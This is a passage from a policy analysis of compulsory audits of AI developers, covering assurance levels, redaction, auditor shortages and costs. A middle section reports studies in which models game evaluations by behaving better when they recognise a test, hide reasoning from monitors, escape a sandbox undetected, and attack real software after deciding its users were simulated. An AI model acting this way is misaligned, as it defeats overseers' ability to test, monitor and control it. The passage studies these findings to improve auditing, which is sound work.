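| AAL-1, limited | For weeks or a few months, answers from several versions of one system, its written reasoning, selected documents and key staff | No glaring problem turned up in this system | Abilities that only skilled testing reveals, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
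| AAL-2, moderate | For months, some of the internals of key systems, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff in several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | For years, the full internals of every model, training data, relevant internal messages, continuous monitoring | The finding very probably holds for the whole company | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware |
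| AAL-4, very high | Continuously, tamper-evident records, the hardware and surprise inspections, with several separate audit teams | The company complied even if it was trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

If the developer that promised monthly tests and missed two months were audited at AAL-1, the auditor might accept the company's statement that every test took place. An AAL-2 auditor would ask for the records. If it checked four of the twelve months at random, it would have a 58% chance of picking at least one with no test. Continuous monitoring at AAL-3 should reveal the first omission within weeks. If the company forged records to cover the gap, the tamper-evident logs of AAL-4 might be needed to prove the forgery.

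Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 audits to become feasible by mid-2026, provided there was investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets.

The Illinois act doesn't match any single level in this scheme. Its auditor can demand the internal documents that an AAL-2 auditor would see, but has no clear right to question staff or test a model, which are part of even an AAL-1 audit. The compliance auditor in the FRONTIER Act would have access to personnel and systems and could come much closer to AAL-2. Neither text requires a particular level, so two auditors could both find a company compliant on very different amounts of evidence. Readers would have to compare the methods described in the two reports to notice the difference.

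An auditor can also examine one thing thoroughly and draw the wrong conclusion about the company. The public version of a model may have excellent safeguards while employees use a more capable version that has fewer of them and can run code on the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error. It can also arise over time, if engineers relax a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when those conditions change. An annual report with no expiry conditions could be out of date for most of the year.

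### What confidentiality does to a report

Companies have good reasons for secrecy. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a detailed account of a security weakness may help an attacker exploit it. But the rules that protect this information can make the audit less reliable.

The Illinois act lets the company restrict the auditor's note-taking and forbid the auditor to keep documents. But auditors of American public companies must keep their working papers for seven years, so that a PCAOB inspector can check whether the evidence supported the opinion. An Illinois auditor could have almost nothing to show an inspector. If the company later denied that a test log had been incomplete, the auditor would have to rely on memory, because only the company would have the log.

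Redactions then remove some of what the auditor wrote. Suppose the full report finds that the company skipped two tests of whether its model could help make a nerve agent. The public version might disclose only that it skipped two tests, and readers couldn't tell whether to be alarmed. It would be worse if the company blacked out the list of models examined, because readers couldn't tell whether even a finding of full compliance covered the most dangerous model.

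Brundage and colleagues suggest full reports for a company's board and executives, and in some cases for regulators, with a redacted version for everyone else. They want reports to have a standard structure that includes the scope, the assurance level and the reasoning. Legislators could also forbid companies to redact the scope, the auditor's access or the overall finding. These details would rarely help a thief, and the rest of the report is hard to interpret without them. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that she expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial rather than technical, which is a reason to settle some of them in advance.

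Technology can reduce the conflict in model tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without revealing its test questions to Google or seeing the model's weights. AVERI put encrypted, unused questions from a safety test into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side could look into, and Google put in the weights. The hardware let both sides confirm beforehand which program would run there, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

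Google therefore couldn't train the model on the questions, and AVERI couldn't copy the weights. The method doesn't help an auditor who needs to interview a safety manager or read the minutes of a release meeting. It also doesn't prevent the model from detecting that it is being tested.

### When the model recognises the test

In 2015 American regulators found that many Volkswagen cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions during them. Volkswagen installed that software deliberately, but a language model may come to behave differently during tests even if nobody at the company that built it intended this.

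A user's apparent identity can be enough to change how a model responds. Transluce's August 2026 study *user awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, tested Claude models with 280 real and invented identities. When the user appeared to be a famous figure in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. The drop was 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and Claude was also less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Most of the 24 models tested, from six families, shifted in the same direction for her.

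Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that these shifts are not obviously harmful. They report a more worrying result about the reasoning that models write before they answer, which auditors read for signs that a model has recognised them. One older model mentioned the user's identity in 64% of these records, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3%, even though their behaviour still changed.

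Telling a model that it is being tested can have a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a single added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

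Anthropic's own audit supports the same conclusion. It used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judging model classified 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts as containing a real choice shaped by awareness of being tested, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published almost nothing about how those choices changed. Readers can't tell whether the model behaved better because it was aware of being tested, or by how much.

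In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported a broader decline in how well models can be monitored, based on tests before their release. According to a summary in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, recent models can solve much harder problems without writing down their reasoning. They are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, and they sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

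In a simulation run by AISI, models tried to escape from a restricted computing environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure comes from the weakest environment tested and a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off, and it excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Even so, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, that some of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

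This makes a clean result less reassuring, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that one model in five is dangerous and that safe models always pass the test. A dangerous model passes 10% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, but 90% of the time if it does. The share of passing models that are dangerous then rises from about 2% when dangerous models don't recognise the test to about 18% when they do.

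| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 90% | 18% |

In the last row, passing the test barely lowers the risk from the original 20%. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, since a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

A company shouldn't be able to dismiss a failed test by saying that the model thought the situation was simulated. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software after reasoning, wrongly, that the people were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often made this mistake and gave invalid reasons for it. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important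 evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

When a model passes a test, auditors can check whether it behaved well because it recognized the test. They can run the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, and report the difference. With access to the model's internals, they can also look for awareness of the test that its written reasoning doesn't mention. An AAL-1 auditor sees only the answers and the written reasoning, so its conclusions weaken the most as models write down less of their reasoning.

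Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Chiodo wants something similar for AI, with auditors sampling a model's work when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is less convinced, and told Krywko that random samples of real use don't let anyone anticipate a new problem. That limitation is serious if the problem is a biological weapon, but it matters less for hiring software, where an auditor can examine thousands of past decisions about real applicants.

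A compliance audit can avoid the difficulty only by drawing a narrower conclusion. For example, the auditor can establish that the company ran its biology test in March and that the model passed, whether or not the model recognised the test. A careful auditor would report exactly that, and add that they did not check whether the model behaves the same way outside the test.

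## Whether there are enough auditors

Auditors with the right skills may be hard to hire. Some opponents of compulsory audits say there are far too few of them, and argue in four steps:

1. A useful audit takes people with rare skills.
2. A mandate would require more audits than those people could carry out.
3. Nobody could train enough new auditors before the mandate took effect.
4. Companies would therefore wait in a queue, or buy reports from people who don't know what to look for.

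In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade associations told legislators in a letter that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. They were opposing AB 1405, the bill that later created California's registry of auditors. The bill proposed some of the professional rules they said were missing, but they could still be right about the shortage of auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in July 2026 and thought the problem it described might explain why California had never enacted an audit mandate. For example, an earlier version of the state's frontier law included a yearly outside audit that the final version lacks.

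Supporters of audits also worry that there are too few auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, praise the Illinois act but say it "describes a profession that does not exist". They run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if such a profession appeared.

### How much work a mandate would create

A rough estimate needs only a few assumptions. Suppose that ten frontier developers each need a yearly audit, and that each audit takes 20 people three months:

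10 × 20 × ¼ year = 50 person-years

Suppose a law covers 10,000 decision systems, such as CV-screening software, and each takes 200 hours to audit. The audits would take 2 million hours in total. If a full-time auditor works about 1,700 hours a year, that is a year's work for roughly 1,200 auditors.

The answers change a great deal with the assumptions:

| What the law requires | Audits a year | Work per audit | Auditors needed |
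|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier audits spread over the year | 10 | 20 people for three months | 50 |
| Frontier audits all in the same three months | 10 | 20 people for three months | 200 during those months |
| Simple bias audits of decision systems | 10,000 | 40 hours | About 240 |
| Broader audits of decision systems | 10,000 | 200 hours | About 1,200 |
| Broader audits of each system and of 20 customers using it | 210,000 | 200 hours | About 25,000 |

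Fifty people is a small workforce, but they would need rare skills. Suppose each frontier team needs two members who understand both biological weapons and how to draw hidden abilities out of a model. Ten audits would add up to full-time work for only five such experts, but running them all at once would take 20. Audits could overlap because the Illinois duty begins on the same day for every developer that already qualifies. Firms could not fill these roles by hiring more accountants. Many people with the right skills work for the developers or used to. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier experts own shares in the companies, and that excluding them all might leave too few qualified auditors.

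For the hiring audits, the difficulty is instead recruiting, training and supervising 1,200 people at once. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 1.5 million accountants and auditors in the United States, and many other people know statistics or employment law. Someone with either background could probably learn the rest in months.

The last row shows that demand for auditors depends heavily on who must commission an audit. The U.S. Senate bill could require a separate evaluation for each of a vendor's customers, while New York lets employers share an audit. A legislator worried about capacity would gain more by getting this rule right than by shortening each audit by a few hours.

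### The auditors who exist now

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the most detailed count of suppliers. It estimated that 524 firms in the UK sold AI assurance, a broad term for services that test AI systems or help companies manage them, and that these firms employed 12,572 people. That is about ten times the 1,200 auditors in the estimate above, in the UK alone.

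Most of those people aren't independent auditors, though. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 had other main businesses, and 33 had adopted AI themselves. Much of what they sold was advice, training or software. But the count left out non-profits and universities, which employ some of the best evaluators.

The number of specialised firms had grown from 17 in a 2023 government study, even though no general British law required audits. The two studies may have counted firms slightly differently, but the growth is large. The quality of the new firms is harder to judge. The trade association techUK, in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, describes a shortage of people who combine technical, legal and ethical skills, with no agreed competency framework and no professional body.

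There are far fewer auditors for frontier models. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, each had only a few dozen staff in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but it doesn't sell audits. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that a pool of qualified frontier auditors "does not meaningfully exist today".

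The large accounting firms could change this. The biggest four employ about 1.5 million people worldwide, and by 2025 they were preparing to sell assurance on AI. Malackowski and Malackowski expect them to hire technical experts without much trouble. These firms already know how to check an organisation against a stated set of controls, which is the form of audit that Illinois requires. They lack a method that combines this work with expert knowledge of frontier models. California has made their entry easier. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of the registry's reporting and independence rules, according to CalMatters.

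Specialist evaluators have technical expertise but usually test models instead of certifying compliance. Many also have research relationships with developers. The Illinois act bars a financial interest, and an unpaid research project may not be one, so Malackowski and Malackowski overstate the ban when they say it covers these relationships.

A team of accountants with a few specialists could probably handle a compliance audit but not an adequacy assessment. A shortage of auditors is therefore a fairly weak objection to the Illinois act and a considerably stronger one to the FRONTIER Act's upper tier.

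### Medical devices and the queue for certificates

The European Union has already required third-party assessments without having enough assessors. It adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017 and began to apply them in May 2021. Manufacturers needed new certificates for many products already on sale, and only assessors ("notified bodies") approved under the new rules could issue them.

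The EU approved notified bodies for medical devices slowly at first. There were 18 in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* by Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association (2026). McCarty reported in November 2022 that pending applications outnumbered completed ones by more than four to one (*Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing*, 2022). Over 17,000 old certificates were due to expire by the end of 2024.

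The EU extended the deadlines for medical devices in 2023 because the capacity of notified bodies was "still not sufficient" despite the steady increase in their number, according to the amendment's text on EU Monitor. Makers of pacemakers and other higher-risk devices got until 31 December 2027, subject to conditions, as the UK government's *Impact of extension of Medical Device Regulations transitional period* explains. The EU gave the same reason in 2024 when it amended the rules for laboratory tests such as blood tests, according to the text on Eurlexa.

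The total number of certificates issued by Team-NB's members nearly doubled in 2024, from 5,727 to 11,292, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. Team-NB put the total at 17,260 by the end of 2025, but manufacturers had filed 25,978 applications by then, according to *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR*.

A newly approved body adds little capacity at first. Of the 41 bodies in Team-NB's survey, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. Likewise, if an official licensed five IVOs for frontier models, one of them might do nearly all the work.

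Manufacturers were also responsible for some of the delays. A European Commission survey summarised in IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* found that most assessors took 13 to 18 months to certify a product together with its manufacturer's quality system. On average, assessors spent 58% of the certification process waiting for the manufacturer. Incomplete applications were the most common reason for refusal. An AI vendor that never kept records of its tests would slow down its auditor in the same way, however many auditors there were.

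The EU had little choice but to extend the deadlines, because manufacturers couldn't sell a device without a valid certificate and hospitals could have lost products they relied on. A shortage of auditors in Illinois would be less disruptive, because a developer can keep selling its models while the public waits for a late annual audit. The U.S. Senate bill requires evaluation before deployment, so a shortage could delay new models and put legislators in a position much closer to the EU's.

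### Large platforms and the speed of the first audits

The EU's Digital Services Act is a more encouraging example. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Soder and Oueslati (2025) point out in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that the EU imposed this duty even though the market for such audits was young.

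The European Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023, and most of them published their first audit reports in late 2024. They found auditors quickly, mainly large accounting and consulting firms. The auditors had to be independent and have relevant expertise, but they didn't need a licence.

People disagree about how thorough those audits were. Critics say auditors relied heavily on benchmarks the platforms had chosen, so a platform with undemanding benchmarks could do well. With 19 wealthy clients and little agreement about what a good audit involved, it was easier to find firms willing to sign a report than to judge how reliable the report was.

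The capacity objection predicts that audits will be either late or shallow, and the two European laws may have produced both failures. The EU screened device assessors strictly, which led to a queue for assessments. It did not license platform auditors, and their reports arrived on time, though some may have been shallow. Illinois doesn't license auditors either, so shallow reports are the more likely problem there. The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments depend on licensed assessors, which makes delay more likely.

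### Rules that buy time

The simplest remedy is to start audits later. Illinois delays its audit duty until a year after the act takes effect. Levi and colleagues see this as time for developers to prepare, and auditors can use it too. Waiting isn't always enough. The EU allowed years of preparation for its medical device rules and still had to extend the deadlines. A delay helps only if someone uses it to train auditors and agree on methods. It can also reward the companies that prepared least, because they get more time when their better-prepared competitors have already paid to prepare.

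Virginia has taken a slower route. Its legislature ordered a study of how the state might license AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects the study to lead to a licensing bill in early 2027. If Virginia later requires audits, it could already know how many licensed firms it has.

In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the one-year countdown to the adequacy assessment starts only when the Under Secretary licenses an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". This avoids requiring companies to hire assessors before any are available. The act's compliance audits have no such condition and would begin a year after enactment.

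The capacity clause has two weaknesses. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, the duty would never begin, so an official who disliked the policy could stall it by being slow. The clause also seems to require only one IVO with room for one client. If there were four very large developers and the first IVO could handle only one, the countdown would still start for all four, and a year later three might have nobody to hire. It would be safer to bring developers in as IVOs had room for them, starting with the one whose models seem most dangerous.

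Soder and Oueslati proposed a different rule for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Outside assessment would be compulsory by default, but a developer could get an exemption if it searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. New assessors would know that they had a market. But because the developer does the searching, it could offer a low fee or unreasonable terms and then report that nobody had accepted. A regulator could check that claim quickly if it kept a list of available assessors.

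OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal evaluations of new models had a more generous exception. If the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation didn't finish an evaluation in time, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when the evaluators were most overloaded, and suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI's version is hard to defend for a model that the evaluators already have reason to fear.

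### Ways to stretch the supply

Subcontracting lets several audits share a rare expert. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could hand part of an assessment to a specialist organisation while remaining responsible for the whole. The specialist would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. In the earlier example, two biology experts spent three months on each of ten audits. If they did only the biological part, and it took three weeks per audit, their total time would fall from five person-years to a little over one. But all ten audits might then depend on the same two people and repeat their mistakes.

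Brundage and colleagues also suggest that if a long waiting period bars someone who recently left a developer from being lead auditor, that person could still do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor. This compromises independence somewhat, but it seems acceptable if it is disclosed in the public report and the lead auditor can understand and challenge the work.

Public money could pay for training. OpenAI has proposed federal grants to new assessment organisations, and Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding that would keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Britain announced an AI Assurance Innovation Fund in September 2025 (techUK, *One year on*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest offering extra training to academic researchers, including graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income.

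Khan raises the possibility that the government could do the frontier assessments itself. Private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but Khan counts only about five frontier developers. Government assessors could also work more easily with classified information about weapons. The government would still have to recruit them from the same small group of experts, at government salaries. Khan identifies those salaries, more than computing costs, as the main constraint on a federal evaluator with about $100 million a year. Government assessment of frontier developers would not help much with auditing 10,000 hiring systems.

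Automation would help more with hiring audits than with frontier audits. If half of the 200 hours in a hiring audit are routine work, such as cleaning data and calculating ratios, and software removes 80% of that half, the audit takes 120 hours. The 10,000 systems then need about 700 auditors instead of 1,200. In a frontier audit, AI tools could search a year of test logs and meeting records far faster than people could, but the staff this frees are comparatively easy to replace. Someone would still have to decide whether the biology test was adequate, and an AI tool that shares the model's blind spots is poorly suited to that.

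### Whether a mandate would create its own auditors

Supporters of mandates reply that the shortage exists partly because audits aren't mandatory. Few people will train for a job that nobody has to pay for, and legislators then cite the lack of trained people as a reason not to require audits. Soder and Oueslati argue that a firm legal duty would give new evaluators the confidence to enter the market and costs would fall as the market grew.

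Reliable demand has produced auditors before. SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines how a company protects its customers' data, became common without any law requiring them. Linford & Co's *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (2026) says that buyers of cloud software began to ask for independent assurance, and within a few years a vendor could hardly win a large contract without it. Linford is an audit firm, so it has an interest in comparing AI audits to SOC 2. The example supports the claim that auditors follow demand, but it also shows that large customers can create that demand without a law.

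Malackowski and Malackowski cite older examples. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products, which were causing fires. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories. Federal securities laws in 1933 and 1934 helped build the modern profession of financial auditing. In their account, someone first finds a way to measure the problem, and a profession then forms around the measurement. Illinois, however, has required the audits before there is agreement on how to measure the safety of a frontier model.

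Fees from compulsory audits could pay for better methods, but they could also support firms that sell the easiest report the law accepts. Brundage and colleagues warn that requiring more than auditors can do encourages them to cut corners. They want public reports, at least quarterly, on the state of the auditing market, including auditors' capacity and the quality of their work. Legislators could use those figures to expand a mandate as auditors became available.

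On current evidence, Illinois's annual compliance audits look feasible by 2028, because they involve few companies and mostly need skills that accounting firms have or can hire. Adequacy assessments should probably begin with one or two developers. For hiring software, a legislature could start by requiring audits of vendors, since one vendor's product may serve 200 employers, and add audits of employers once there are enough auditors.

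## What audits cost, and the objection that they are unworkable

The auditor's fee is usually the smaller part of what an audit costs a company. The company's staff also have to prepare records and fix weak controls, a product may have to wait until the auditor finishes, and any outsider who sees the company's secrets might leak them. When cost estimates differ widely, it is often because they include different items.

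### Fees and preparation

Firms that sell New York's bias audits mostly quote their prices privately, so reliable public figures are scarce. At an assumed rate of $250 an hour, a simple bias audit that takes 40 hours would cost $10,000, and a broader one that takes 200 hours would cost $50,000. Neither sum includes the employer's own work, such as matching applicants' answers about race to the software's scores.

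The best-known figures on preparation come from a 2021 study for the European Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. For a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, they estimated that meeting the planned EU requirements would add about €29,000, or 17%. A company with no quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. In its own proposal, the Commission put compliance much lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, largely because it left out work that it expected companies to do anyway. Verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500.

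The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation is partly funded by technology companies, used the same study to calculate that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. It put the law's total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that most of the €400,000 was for a quality management system, which many companies already have. They also objected that the think tank had reached €31 billion by applying the 17% to all spending on AI, when only about a tenth of systems would count as high-risk. The researchers' criticism seems right, but their own figures are also weak, because they are based on assumed staff hours, no company having yet complied with the law, and leave out the costs of delay and leaks.

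Legislative estimates mostly show what a bill would cost the government. For AB 1018, the California bill on automated decisions, the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) collected estimates from state bodies. UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, expected to spend $42 million at first and about $24 million a year afterwards. These figures include audits, administration, staff training and changes to its systems, with no separate figure for audits.

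The estimates also depend on what each agency thought the bill covered. The State Water Board feared the bill might cover Excel workbooks and expected to spend millions of dollars a year. The prisons department expected no immediate cost because it did not think it used any automated decision systems, although it listed several tools that score prisoners' risk of reoffending.

CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, told legislators that the bill would cost four state bodies nearly $80 million and businesses billions. UC Health's estimate makes up more than four-fifths of the $80 million, and the total adds one-time costs to annual ones. The figure for businesses comes from the bill's opponents and deserves little weight without a calculation to support it.

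Government costs can also be tiny when companies do most of the work. The Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) estimated that a bill on automated decisions would cost the state $46,190 in the first year. That figure does not include what companies would spend.

Supervising the auditors also costs money. California's Government Operations Agency expected a registry of AI auditors to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That version of the bill let the agency recover its costs through enrolment fees. If 100 auditors enrolled, each would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year to cover the full cost, and they would pass it on to their clients.

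### Delay and leaks

Where a law requires an evaluation before deployment, as the U.S. Senate bill does, the wait could cost more than the audit. If a frontier developer expects a new model to bring in $200 million a month, a one-month wait postpones $200 million of revenue. Most of that money arrives later, but some customers may move to a rival that releases first. Society loses much less than the developer when this happens, because those customers still get a model. Estimates of the cost of delay should therefore report the developer's losses separately from society's.

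The cost of leaks is even harder to estimate. Suppose the theft of a model's weights would cost its developer $5 billion. If an audit adds a one in 1,000 chance of theft, the expected loss is $5 million, which could exceed the auditor's fee. At one in 100,000, the expected loss is $50,000. There is no good data for choosing between these probabilities, and the risk depends heavily on whether the auditor works on the company's premises or takes copies away.

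Trade associations raised a related worry about California's frontier law, SB 53. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the risk summaries that developers send to the state. That risk is a reason to improve security at the receiving agency, but it is a weaker objection to audits in which the auditor reads documents in a locked room and takes nothing out.

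### What companies paid under Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, is the closest precedent with a long record of costs. Under section 404(a), a public company's managers assess whether its controls over financial reporting work. Under section 404(b), its outside auditor gives a separate opinion on the same controls. The Illinois auditor similarly assesses whether a developer's internal controls make staff follow the safety plan.

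In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) predicted that the managers' part would cost an average of $91,000 per company per year. It didn't include the auditor's fee. Financial Executives International, an association of the executives who pay these bills, then surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion. They had spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year:

| First-year cost | Average per company |
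|---|---|
| Auditor's fee for section 404 | $1.30 million |
| Consultants, software and other outside help | $1.72 million |
| Company's own staff | $1.34 million |

Even excluding the auditor's fee, these companies spent more than 30 times what the SEC had predicted. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the prediction was an average that included much smaller companies, but the SEC clearly underestimated the cost.

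The average cost then fell to $3.8 million in the second year and $2.9 million in the third, according to the association's later surveys, although the sample changed each time. Companies had already documented their controls and only had to update the documents. In 2007 regulators also replaced the first auditing standard with a shorter one that let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls. An SEC survey found that the average cost for companies with an outside audit fell from $2.87 million before that change to $2.33 million after it.

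AI companies might save less with experience, because a test of a model's biological knowledge may need rewriting for the next model, while the controls over a payroll system change little from year to year. The drop in costs after 2007 is more encouraging, because it came partly from regulators noticing that auditors were checking too much.

Small companies always had the strongest complaint about cost. The Government Accountability Office found that in 2004 public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for companies worth over $1 billion. Regulators repeatedly postponed section 404(b) for companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently, though their managers must still do their own assessment. In 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies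 for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to many companies with revenue below $100 million.

Peter Iliev (2010) compared small companies just above and just below the $75 million line and found that Section 404 made reported earnings more conservative but, on balance, reduced the companies' market value. But exempting small companies may discourage growth, since Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found signs that some stayed small to remain under the line.

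### The burden on the two companies

Section 404 gives a rough way to estimate the total cost of an AI audit from the auditor's fee. In the first year, companies spent about $2.35 on preparation for every dollar they paid the auditor. The estimate assumes that the same ratio holds for AI, that a broad audit of hiring software costs $50,000, and that a frontier audit takes 20 people three months at $500 an hour, or about $4.25 million.

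| Company | Yearly revenue | Fee plus preparation | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CV-screening vendor | $4 million | $168,000 | 4.2% |
| Large rival with a similar product | $400 million | $168,000 | 0.04% |
| Frontier developer just above the Illinois threshold | $500 million | $14.2 million | 2.8% |
| Larger frontier developer | $20 billion | $14.2 million | 0.07% |

The small vendor bears 100 times the burden of its large rival because the auditor does nearly the same work for both. Checking the statistics takes as long for software with 200 customers as for software with 20,000. If the small vendor makes a 10% profit, the audit takes 42% of it. In practice, a large company's audit would cost somewhat more because the company has more data and more versions of its product, but it would not cost 100 times more.

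With 200 customers, the small vendor could recover the cost by charging each employer an extra $840 a year. A new competitor with ten customers would have to charge each of them $16,800, and might never enter the market. If every employer needed a separate audit, 200 simple bias audits at $10,000 each would cost $2 million, half of the vendor's revenue. One shared audit at that price would cost $50 per employer.

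Revenue can also be a misleading measure of whether a company can afford an audit, because a company with little revenue may have raised billions from investors. Over three years, the start-up in the earlier FRONTIER Act example earned $60 million in revenue and spent $2 billion. A $14.2 million audit would take 71% of its average yearly revenue but only about 2% of its average yearly spending, so the company could afford it.

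Khan describes audits and pre-release tests as a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier, and notes that OpenAI's federal proposal left open where the threshold would be set and who would pay. The usual remedy is a size threshold, and SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The trade associations objected to this too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful and risky model. The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened made the same point.

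Their objection is reasonable, but it conflicts with the complaint about cost, since a law based only on a model's risk would make small developers pay for audits too. DeepSeek is also a weaker example than it looks. It trained its V3 model with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the amount that makes a model a frontier model under these laws, so SB 53 would not have covered it whatever the revenue threshold. Publicly subsidizing audits for the few small companies that do build dangerous models would be safer than exempting them.

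### Auditing without an agreed measure of safety

Cost alone doesn't make audits unworkable. Some opponents object more fundamentally that an auditor cannot make the findings the law requires. They argue that experts don't agree on how to measure safety, that the system changes after the audit, that a general-purpose model has too many uses to check, and that no single public body understands every industry.

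For frontier models, the most serious of these problems is the lack of a measure. Khan notes that no accepted method exists for measuring loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself, and that even tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks lack agreed methods. Legal definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

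A compliance audit avoids most of this difficulty because the auditor checks only whether the developer kept its promises. This is a good answer to the claim that no useful audit is possible, but it doesn't apply to audits meant to establish more than that. Khan also points out that checking a developer against its own framework doesn't show whether its public report is complete.

An auditor can also examine the developer's reasoning. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that an independent evaluator review each large developer's risk report and say publicly whether the information was adequate, the analysis rigorous and the redactions justified. An expert can find a flaw in an argument without a scale for scoring the model. For example, if a developer concludes that its model can't help with a pathogen because it failed twenty easy questions, the evaluator can reject that conclusion.

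Anthropic has changed its position. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the company as saying in 2024 that it wasn't obvious which standards would be appropriate, and that the way to find out was to build a prototype. By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing by qualified third parties, and wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. Experts still hadn't agreed on a measure, but Amodei thought waiting for one had become more dangerous because the risks were now "clearly here".

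For hiring software this part of the objection is much weaker, because auditors already have the impact ratio, flawed as it is.

### Systems that change, and models with countless uses

If the CV-screening vendor updates its software every week and each update requires a new $50,000 audit, the fees alone come to $2.6 million a year, or 65% of its revenue. If the vendor needs only one audit a year, the audit report may describe a version of the software that is no longer in use.

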